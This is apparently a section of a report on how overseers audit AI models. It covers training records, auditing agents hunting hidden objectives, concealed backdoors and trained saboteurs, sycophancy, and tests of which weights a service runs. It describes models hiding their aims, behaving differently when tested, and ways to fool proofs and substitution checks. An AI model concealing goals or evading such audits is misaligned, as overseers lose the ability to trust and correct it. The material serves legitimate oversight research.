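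Trying many scaffolds is expensive. The 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra in the table above together cost about $358,500 and covered only two scaffolds on one benchmark. An overseer would do better to ask the developer for its strongest scaffold, with the tools, permissions and memory settings it normally uses, and test the model with both that scaffold and one built independently. The developer's scaffold is likely to suit the model best, but the independent one guards against a developer that hands over a weak scaffold to make its model look less dangerous.

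If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in any realistic scaffold, the overseer learns that the weights are capable of it. If it fails, the overseer learns much less, and should report the tools, permissions, budget and number of attempts along with the score. A rule that restricts models above a capability level should also leave a margin for better scaffolds.

The right size for that margin is hard to judge. Most of the figures above come from one benchmark of puzzle games with fixed rules, and its scoring gives especially low marks to scaffolds that lose earlier information. A 30-point gap there does not imply the same gap in programming or biology. The benchmark's standard scaffold also left room for improvement, whereas a scaffold can add little to a task that a model already does well in a simple chat.

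To judge how a system behaves, the overseer needs the setup the developer actually uses even more than the developer's strongest one. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so an unfamiliar scaffold may affect how a model behaves. If the product uses teams of agents, the overseer has to test teams and know which agents can read each other's messages and what happens to work that a checker rejects.

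## What do training data, checkpoints and post-training records show that final weights do not?

Tests of a deployed system show how it behaves, but rarely why. The final weights preserve very little of the training history that produced them, but the developer's training records can show when a trait appeared, what probably caused it and whether anyone noticed it before release.

### Why weights don't record their own history

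Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each based on a batch of examples. If $\theta_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ is the next batch, $L$ measures the error and $\eta$ sets the size of the step, the simplest rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

where $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the error rises fastest. Each step overwrites the old weights and merges the whole batch into a single adjustment.

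A toy model with one weight shows how training can lose information about the data. Suppose the model has to guess a number, and $L$ is the average squared difference between its guess and the numbers in the batch. The batch then affects the weight's adjustment only through its average. A batch containing 1 and 3 changes the weight in the same way as a batch containing 2 and 2, so nobody can tell from the weight which batch the developer used.

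Large models can sometimes recite passages from their training text, but their weights contain no list of sources and no record of which examples taught a habit. Inferring the training data from a model's behaviour is also risky. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports an experiment on Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Versions fine-tuned only on coding problems still learned to present both sides of an argument and to lean liberal. An auditor who noticed these habits might have attributed them to political training data that didn't exist.

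Final weights show even less about rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The weights don't record the reasons for a score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, gives the example of a reward of 0.42, which doesn't reveal that the model was guessing about obscure subjects. A model that learns to cheat its grader gets higher scores, so the score alone looks like progress. The guide recommends saving every attempt in full, with a separate score for each part of the reward and labels for suspicious behaviour. Researchers can then use these records to investigate new questions about old training runs.

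### What each record holds

| Record | What it contains | What it can help explain |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and filters | Where the text came from, what the developer removed and why | Gaps in knowledge, or high scores on test questions the model had already seen |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights from different moments | When a trait appeared |
| Fine-tuning sets | Example conversations, and pairs of better and worse answers | Habits that the developer taught, deliberately or not |
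| Reward signals and graders | The rules, ratings and models that scored answers, and how much each counted | Why training favoured one kind of answer |
| Internal evaluations | The developer's own tests, including ones the model failed | What the developer measured, and what it never checked |
| Decision logs | Who approved the release, on what evidence and over which objections | Whether the developer knew about a problem |

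Ai2 publishes unusually complete records. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) describes an Ai2 model that has 267 public checkpoints, saved at least every 1,000 steps. In the second stage of training, Ai2 trained several versions of the model and averaged their weights to make the final one. The final weights therefore didn't come directly from any single training run, and nobody could recover the individual versions' weights from the average without the checkpoints.

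Leading developers usually release much less. Most post-training datasets behind leading models are not public, and *Fixing It in Post* adds that the developers reveal little about how they built them.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether auditors could discover an aim that a developer had deliberately hidden in a model. The researchers first trained a model on documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, which score answers during training. The documents claimed, for example, that reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, even where chocolate made no sense, and to answers that gave the atomic number after any mention of a chemical element. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. It also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents,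 so it had apparently learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models. Finally, the researchers trained it to conceal that aim.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. The successful teams analysed the model's internals, tried to provoke it into revealing its objective and searched the training data. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that not every team succeeded even after tens of researcher-hours.

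The training data gave the most direct evidence, because the documents described the biases in plain English. Provoking the model or studying its internals could reveal an odd interest in reward models, but the documents also showed where that interest came from and listed biases that a tester would probably not have guessed. The result doesn't show how much the data contributed on its own, since every team that had the data also had the weights. A real developer is unlikely to have a file that states a model's hidden aim so clearly.

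### Later tests of what auditors need

Human contests like this are hard to repeat. People can't play again once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out. Later studies have therefore used AI agents as auditors.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) comes closest to measuring what the training data adds. In the study, an agent had to decide whether a customer had fine-tuned a model for harmful purposes. It examined eight harmful models and five harmless ones, 20 times each, with different tools. The table shows how many of the harmful cases it caught when the researchers allowed false alarms in at most 1% of harmless ones.

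| What the agent could use | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|
| Queries to the models before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% |
| Queries and data | 20.3% |
| Queries, data and a standard test with harmful requests | 35.6% |
| All of these, with tests adapted to the data, a summary of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

Querying alone failed because several of the models behaved normally until somebody used a particular phrase or code. The training data often contained that phrase, so the agent could find out what to ask. The data was much less useful when each example looked innocent. The agent did worst on a model that had learned bad behaviour from number sequences written by another model that behaved badly.

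The smaller differences in the table mean little. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so one extra false alarm could change a result drastically. One combination with nearly all the tools caught 4.2% of harmful cases when false alarms were limited to 1%, but 59.5% when the limit was 5%. A second agent that reviewed ten separate audits, all using only queries and data, caught 49.4% of harmful cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

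*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors without access to the models' training data. The researchers made 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write varied openings, which the tested model then continued as plain text. Tools that examined the model's internals helped with some versions but did less well overall.

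The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. An auditor who finds nothing wrong therefore needs the training records to judge how much that means, because it is weaker evidence for a model of the second kind.

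### Finding when a trait appeared

An auditor can give the same test to a series of checkpoints and see when in training the result changes. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) did this for sycophancy, the tendency to give way to users who offer no new evidence. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open models.

Each test began with a short moral story. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai inserted a verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", as if the model had already given it. The user then disagreed, and the model gave a second verdict. Models sometimes change their minds without any pressure, so the researchers repeated the test with a neutral remark in place of the disagreement. The measure of sycophancy is the difference:

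$$S = P(\text{model changes its verdict} \mid \text{user disagrees}) - P(\text{model changes its verdict} \mid \text{neutral remark})$$

The neutral-remark control matters a lot for early checkpoints. At the end of the first stage of pre-training, Ai2's OLMo-3 7B abandoned the inserted verdict after 46% of neutral remarks.

Its sycophancy then rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, just after Ai2 added data containing instructions. Apertus, a Swiss open model, had low sycophancy until developers fine-tuned it on example conversations, when the figure rose from 0.10 to 0.27. A third model, K2-Horizon, was already sycophantic at its first public checkpoint. Most of these models were sycophantic before post-training, which rewards agreeable answers and is often blamed for sycophancy. Post-training raised sycophancy in some models and lowered it in others, usually by a modest amount.

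Post-training had a much larger effect on *which* questions made a model change its verdict. Hermes-3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chat model share a base model. When the user disagreed about the peanuts, the chance of a changed verdict rose from 12% to 94% for Hermes-3 and from 49% to 60% for Meta's model. An overseer can't safely assume that two products built on the same base have the same weak points.

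A model's earlier checkpoints are a better guide to its behavior than a different model with the same base. For Tülu-3 70B, Huang and Cai identified the 48 questions, a fifth of the total, on which the finished model gave way most under pressure. A list made from the checkpoint just before the last stage of training included about 43 of them (90%), compared with 24 (50%) for a list made from the other model. An auditor with limited time could use the earlier checkpoint to decide what to test first.

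These results show when a change happened but not exactly what caused it, because developers often change the data, the training method and other settings at the same time. The tests also covered only 240 questions of each type, all in English and with two possible verdicts.

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints of post-training shows the net change, which can hide changes that cancel out. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct became stronger when the model learned from example answers, then weaker when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

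Checkpoints also let researchers trace changes inside a model during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) looks for checkpoints where accuracy or internal activity changes suddenly, then trains a tool called a crosscoder to find internal patterns that these checkpoints share. The paper then measures how much each pattern contributes to the model's performance at each checkpoint. This shows which patterns appear, persist or vanish, but not which training examples produced them.

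### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Kocher and colleagues used a simpler comparison to re-examine the hidden-objective experiment. Their method, Diff Mining, gives the same ordinary web text to a model before and after fine-tuning and compares the scores for every possible next token. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{after}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

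where $\ell$ is the score. A recommended setting uses the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. At each position, the software notes the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts which tokens come up most often. A model fine-tuned on documents about cakes tends to give "cake" a slightly higher score even in texts about something else. The increase is usually too small to change what the model writes, so ordinary conversations would not reveal it.

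Kocher and colleagues tried this on an open copy of Anthropic's experiment, which other researchers had built with Llama 3.3 70B. The most boosted tokens included several forms of "AI", along with "chocolate", "aluminum" and "atomic". The tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases, even though the model had been trained to hide them. With Spanish and multilingual texts, the boosted tokens included words for colours, which matched an invented preference for colour words in Spanish answers.

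Matching a third of the biases is a good result for one automatic search, but the tokens are only clues. An auditor couldn't tell from the word "chocolate" that the model adds it to recipes to please a grader, and Kocher and colleagues already had the list of biases when they looked for matches. The method needs only the models' output scores, not their internals, but it does need the earlier version, so someone who has only the final weights cannot use it.

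When researchers compare the internals of two versions of a model, an unfamiliar pattern may come from the new text used in the comparison rather than from the new weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a check in which researchers pair the old model with the new data and the new model with the old data. They attribute to fine-tuning only the patterns that appear when both the model and the data are new.

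### From a clue to a cause

An auditor who knows at which stage a trait appeared and has the data from that stage can remove the suspect examples, train again and see whether the trait disappears. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, did this with a version of OLMo 2 that had started to help with some harmful requests it previously refused. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that removing the examples its method picked out significantly reduced the behaviour. The researchers could run this experiment because Ai2 publishes the whole training process. As Ai2 explains, this let them change one component and compare the result with an official checkpoint.

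The same approach often fails for broader habits. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, researchers tried to stop Olmo from telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern". The researchers used several methods to choose the documents most likely to cause the habit, but removing 10% of the documents made no difference. For most of the behaviours tested, mainly excepting refusal of requests, these methods did no better than removing documents at random.

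These findings are compatible because a specific change in refusals may depend on a small set of examples, while a general manner of speaking can follow from almost any data written in an assistant's style. The filtering experiment used a simplified form of fine-tuning, so full training might give somewhat different results.

Researchers can still use training data to predict the direction of a change without identifying the individual examples responsible. Sun, Conmy and Engels used only the preference data to predict how Olmo's values would shift, before the model was trained on it. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 would mean the prediction ranked every change correctly. A developer could use such a forecast as a warning before spending money on training.

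### Why GPT-4o began to flatter its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to post-training and to the decision to release the update.

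OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. If signal $i$ gives an answer the score $r_i$ and has weight $w_i$, the combined reward is, in simple form,

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

These $w_i$ are settings chosen by the developer, not weights of the model. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an invented example, the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the candid answer scores higher. If user ratings make up 30% of the reward, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68. The new balance teaches the model to flatter, even though neither signal is absurd by itself.

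OpenAI believes something similar happened. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish the size of each signal, so outsiders cannot test the explanation.

OpenAI's standard test results looked good before it released the update, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and did not name sycophancy, which none of the tests required for release measured. OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the test results and user feedback than to the expert testers' impressions. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was misbehaving.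 It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

An auditor with both sets of weights could have shown that the new model was more sycophantic, but only if they had thought to test for it. They could not have learned from the weights about the thumbs-up signal, the testers' unease or OpenAI's reasons for going ahead. Before the release, a list of the planned tests might have been more useful than any of these. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so a reader who compared the rules with the list could have noticed that the tests didn't cover it.

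OpenAI later used training records to explain a much less serious habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. The cause was a reward signal that favoured creature metaphors in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in all other responses. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other personalities.

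OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone identified the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

### Where records fall short

Records contain only what somebody chose to measure and keep. OpenAI's release tests gave no score for sycophancy because none of them measured it. A developer may also discard failed training runs, or hand over only the records that support its explanation. Even where the law requires a developer to document training, an overseer has to ask what the records leave out.

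Complete records can be too large to read. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations and summarised the results. The overall summaries and scores revealed only one saboteur, but a human researcher identified all three within two hours by reading some of the most suspicious transcripts. Notes on individual transcripts usually mentioned the evidence against the other two, but it was lost when the software combined the notes. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so a more careful one would presumably be harder to find.

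Some records are also hard to share. Users' ratings are attached to their conversations, which may contain medical or family details. The mix of data and rewards is among a developer's most valuable trade secrets. An auditor could search these records on the developer's premises and take away only the findings, but other experts would then have trouble checking those findings.

Some traits will surprise even a reader who has all of these records. The changes to GPT-4o looked harmless individually, and no reader would expect training on a list of numbers to make a model behave badly. In such cases, an overseer learns more by testing the model first, then searching the records for an explanation.

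### Can a developer prove which data it used?

An auditor who receives a dataset has to trust that the developer trained the model on it. Jia and colleagues proposed a way to check this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer saves checkpoints during training, together with the data and settings used between them. The auditor repeats the training for some of these intervals and compares each result with the next checkpoint. To show that it didn't invent the records later, the developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each one when it is made. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the data, but it no longer matches if anyone changes the record.

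Checking a random sample of intervals usually catches large frauds but can easily miss small ones. If 10% of the intervals are false, 20 random checks find at least one about 88% of the time. If the developer hid its secret data in one interval out of 10,000, even 100 checks would find it only about 1% of the time. Small datasets can change a model's behaviour considerably, so the auditor should check all of the final fine-tuning and use sampling only for the much longer pre-training.

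Repeating the calculation also doesn't prove that the data is genuine. In the toy model, an auditor who repeated a step with 2 and 2 would get the right weight even if the developer had used 1 and 3. Exact matches are much harder to arrange in a large model, but an auditor has to accept small differences because chips round differently. A dishonest developer could look for innocent data that gives a result within that margin. Other researchers soon found ways to fake the early proofs.

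*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added a test that is harder to fool. A model is better at predicting examples it has just seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the developer used a batch shortly before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict the batch unusually well. The developer also has to commit in advance to the random number that determines the order of the data, so it cannot try many orders and keep a convenient one. These methods caught all the attacks known from earlier research, but they may not catch new ones, and a handful of secret examples remains difficult to detect.

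All these checks require the developer to hand over data and checkpoints. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid this, because they let one party prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. But they require so much extra computation that early demonstrations used models far smaller than a commercial chatbot.

A valid proof would show which data a model was trained on, which matters if a developer has a reason to lie about it. It would not have prevented the GPT-4o release, because OpenAI knew which signals it had used but misjudged their combined effect.

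## How can an overseer tell which weights are being served?

An overseer who has a weights file and an account with the service that supposedly runs it may still not know whether the service is using those weights. The overseer can get statistical evidence by comparing the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Special hardware or a cryptographic proof can give stronger evidence, but only if the provider cooperates.

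### One name for several models

A company can attach a product name to any weights it likes. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each request in ChatGPT. The router's choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on users' behaviour, including when they switched models themselves. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models took over. The same question could therefore go to different weights depending on its wording, the user's earlier activity or the date.

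Companies also change the weights behind a name. In a staged rollout, a new version goes to a small share of users first. In a trial, some users get one version and the rest get another. A silent update replaces the old version without an announcement. Safety classifiers can reroute individual requests as well. If $\rho_j$ is the probability that a request $x$ from user $u$ at time $t$ goes to weights $\theta_j$ with configuration $c_j$, then what users get is a mixture:

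$$P(y \mid x, u, t) = \sum_j \rho_j(x, u, t)\, P(y \mid x;\ \theta_j, c_j)$$

Tests from one account in one week may miss models served to other users or at other times. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) drew attention to changes over time by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that updates still go largely unmonitored because most tests cost too much to repeat regularly.

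Resellers can save money by swapping in a cheaper model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found that 187 research papers had used 17 unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, and they tested three of these services closely. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's official API, but models sold under that name by the three services answered only about 37% correctly. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares answers to specially chosen questions with those of known models. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with a different model as evidence of substitution, not proof, and a pass applies only to the period of the test.

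Public bodies depend on intermediaries too. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government site where people vote on answers from anonymous chatbots. The site accesses its models through OpenRouter, Hugging Face and similar services, so its ranking partly reflects how those services run each model.

### What a hash identifies

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. If a developer publishes the hash of its weights, an overseer can check that a file it receives is the same one by computing that file's hash and comparing the two.

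The hash of a weights file doesn't show which model a server runs. A provider can keep the right file on disk and show its hash on request while answering customers with another model. Ordinary chat replies don't depend on the hash.

Hashes are also too strict for some purposes, because reordering the tables of weights or editing a text label changes the hash but not the model's calculations. Patodiya first compared the faulty Ollama files with rebuilt ones by hashing the tables in file order, so every rebuild was wrongly reported as different.

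### Comparing two samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a standard one in statistics: deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. The overseer sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service, many times each. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability of choosing prompt $x$, and $P$ and $Q$ are the answer distributions of the trusted copy and the service, the null hypothesis is

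$$H_0:\quad \pi(x)\,P(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\,Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for all } x, y$$

The test measures the distance between the samples by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let $z$ be a prompt with its answer, and let $k(z, z')$ measure how similar two of these are. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{z,z' \sim \pi P}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}_{z,z' \sim \pi Q}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi P,\ z' \sim \pi Q}[k(z,z')]$$

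The most effective $k$ in the study counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. Suppose pairs of answers from the trusted copy match at 60% of positions, pairs from the service also match at 60%, and mixed pairs, with one answer from each, match at 50%. The MMD is then 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. The MMD would be zero if mixed pairs also matched at 60%.

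Small samples differ by chance, so the overseer needs to know how large an MMD chance alone could produce. One way to estimate this is to shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and recompute the MMD each time. If very few shuffles give an MMD as large as the original, the overseer rejects $H_0$.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, averaging ten answers per snippet. Their test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% for quantized models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. It detected nearly every swap between different models, but its power fell to about 75% for swaps within Meta's Llama family. It also detected fine-tuning on code even in the Wikipedia answers, so an overseer may not need to guess what a provider trained the model to do.

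They then tested 31 commercial versions of four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and 11 gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. All of Perplexity's versions failed. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. This doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the weights. Its answers also varied less than they should have, which a different sampling setting could explain. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test. The paper discloses this and reports that no host saw the results before publication.

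### Ranking one answer among a hundred

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test designed to be harder for a dishonest provider to detect. It sends each prompt to the service only once and uses prompts from real conversations, because sending the same odd prompt ten times looks suspicious.

The overseer generates 100 answers to the same prompt with a trusted copy. The copy then scores all 101 answers by how far down its own list of likely next tokens each chosen token came, averaging the logarithms of these positions. If $s_i$ is the score of the service's answer to prompt $i$ and $s_{ij}$ are the $m = 100$ reference scores, the rank is

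$$r_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{s_{ij} < s_i\}$$

with ties broken at random. If the service runs the same model in the same way, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the 100, so over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard test, the Cramér–von Mises test, measures how uneven they are.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated providers that make the substitution in only part of their traffic. They averaged the test's power over substituted shares from 0 to 100%. A test that could not detect substitution would average about 0.05, its false alarm rate.

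| What the provider changed | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization, three models | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| 8-bit quantization, three models | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Hidden prompt that encourages harmful answers, two models | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Both tests detect differences in output text, whatever causes them. They detected a hidden prompt much more easily than 8-bit quantization, even though the prompt leaves the weights unchanged and quantization changes nearly all of them.

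One of the results for real hosts was misleading. The MMD test flagged Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in only 18.8%. Because of a tokenization mismatch, Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position and invalidated the MMD test's position-by-position comparison. Once the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's detection rate fell to 21.1%. Both tests flagged two hosts' versions of a small Llama model as different from the trusted copy in at least 94% of trials.

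### Replaying an answer with the same random numbers

Much of the difficulty comes from randomness in how software picks tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) largely removes this problem by having the service and the overseer use the same random numbers. Many serving programs add random noise to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total, which gives each token the same chance of being chosen as drawing from the softmax probabilities would. A number called the seed determines the noise, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the noise.

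The overseer feeds the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy in a single pass, adds the same noise and checks each choice. If the service returned token $v$ and the trusted copy would have chosen $\hat v$, the discrepancy is

$$\delta = (z_{\hat v} + T g_{\hat v}) - (z_v + T g_v)$$

where $z$ is the score, $g$ the noise and $T$ the temperature. Suppose two tokens score 2.0 and 1.8, their noise is 0.1 and 0.6, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the second token should win. If the service returned the first, $\delta$ is 0.3. Rounding can reverse a near-tie, but it then leaves only a tiny $\delta$. The overseer averages $\delta$ over many tokens and compares it with the average from set-ups known to be honest.

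When a provider is honest, more than 98% of tokens typically match the trusted results exactly. The method distinguished 4-bit quantization from honest service almost perfectly within 300 tokens, the length of one long answer. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit storage of the model's working memory, a subtler change. It had more trouble when the trusted results came from several kinds of chip. In that case, it failed to detect that one Qwen model was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, because ordinary rounding differences hid the change.

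At a temperature of zero there is no noise, so the overseer doesn't need the seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this to test five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, with 2,000 prompts each. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's resembled an 8-bit version, as both companies advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest host could pass this test by using the right model only when a customer asks for a temperature of zero.

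A variant called Activation-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization from two tokens. The provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal values with each answer, and the overseer compares it with values from the trusted copy. A provider could generate an answer with a cheap model and then run the right model over the text to produce a convincing record. But this would cost as much as generating the answer with the right model, so it makes sense only if the provider has a motive other than saving money.

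### Testing without the weights

The rank-based test and DiFR both need a trusted copy of the weights. For closed models, usually only the developer, or an overseer the developer has given a copy, can use either method.

Others can use the official API as the reference. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick a letter, number or colour from a list. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. With five such questions and 250 requests in all, the test had high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. An audit of one reseller's model cost between $0.003 and $0.048. However, changing the system prompt or sampling settings could make a genuine model fail, and a reseller that recognises the questions could pass by sending them to the real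 model.

An overseer can also compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. The method of Chauvin and colleagues requests a single token and tracks the probabilities that some APIs report with it. It can detect one step of fine-tuning at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that uses only the token itself. Its null hypothesis is that the weights have not changed, $\theta_0 = \theta_1$, but its list of detectable changes includes edits to the system prompt, which do not alter the weights. An alarm therefore shows that something changed, but the company has to explain what.

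### Partial and rare substitution

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) gives the most sceptical assessment of these tests. Patodiya cites it as finding that output-based checks are unreliable against quantized or partial substitution. According to Zhu and colleagues, it shows that providers can evade detection by quantizing the model, swapping in another model at random or treating benchmark questions differently. The near-zero power against 8-bit quantization in the table above supports this. DiFR reports better results on quantization, but it needs the weights and, for normal traffic, a provider that cooperates over seeds.

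Partial substitution is hard to detect for a mathematical reason. If a service sends a random share $q$ of requests to another model with answer distribution $R$, then $Q = (1-q)P + qR$, and

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = q^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P, R)$$

Substituting 10% of requests therefore produces only 1% of the distance that a full swap would. In August 2025, Anthropic initially misrouted 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. Substituting that share would produce less than a ten-thousandth of the full-swap distance.

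For rare faults, an overseer can instead look for individual wrong answers. If a service handles 0.8% of requests wrongly, and each request is independent, the chance that 100 test queries miss every one is

$$(1 - 0.008)^{100} \approx 0.45$$

For a 95% chance of meeting at least one, the overseer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.992} \approx 373$$

queries. But the overseer also has to recognise the wrong answer. If only one in ten affected answers looks unusual, the number of queries rises to about 3,700. Faults may also cluster on particular users, as Anthropic's did. All 373 queries from one account might then reach a healthy server, so an overseer should spread them over many accounts and days.

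### Hardware that reports what it runs

Some chips can sign a report on the software they are running, a process called attestation. The chip contains a secret key from its manufacturer. When the machine starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software it loads. The overseer sends a random number, and the chip signs this number together with the hashes. The signature shows that the report is new and comes from a genuine chip. If the approved software checks the hash of the weights before loading them, the report also covers the weights. The answers have to travel over an encrypted connection tied to the same report, or the provider could attest one machine and answer from another.

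This protection now reduces throughput only slightly, at least when engineers set it up well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of about 1 to 3% on Nvidia's B200 chips, but 30 to 40% with standard serving software. A service that needs 1,000 chips without the protection would need about 10 to 30 more at the lower loss and about 430 to 670 more at the higher one. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also reports a fairly stable loss on an older chip.

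An overseer who relies on attestation has to trust the chip makers and whoever reviewed the approved software. The company under inspection may also own the machines, which gives it more opportunity to tamper with them than an outside hacker has.

### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference can remove the need to trust the chip. The provider first publishes a hash-like commitment to its weights. It then sends an output with a proof that the committed weights produced it from the given input. The overseer can check the proof much faster than the provider can create it. In a zero-knowledge version, the overseer learns nothing else about the weights.

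Creating the proofs is still slow. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), published systems take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, or between 20 seconds and 15 minutes for a 1,000-token answer. Systems with a published comparison to ordinary inference are roughly 10 to 1,000 times slower. Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds.

Some older estimates make proofs look far slower than they are. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. This estimate multiplies zkLLM's 803 seconds by 2,000, but those 803 seconds already cover 2,048 tokens, so proving a finished answer in one pass would take about 13 minutes.

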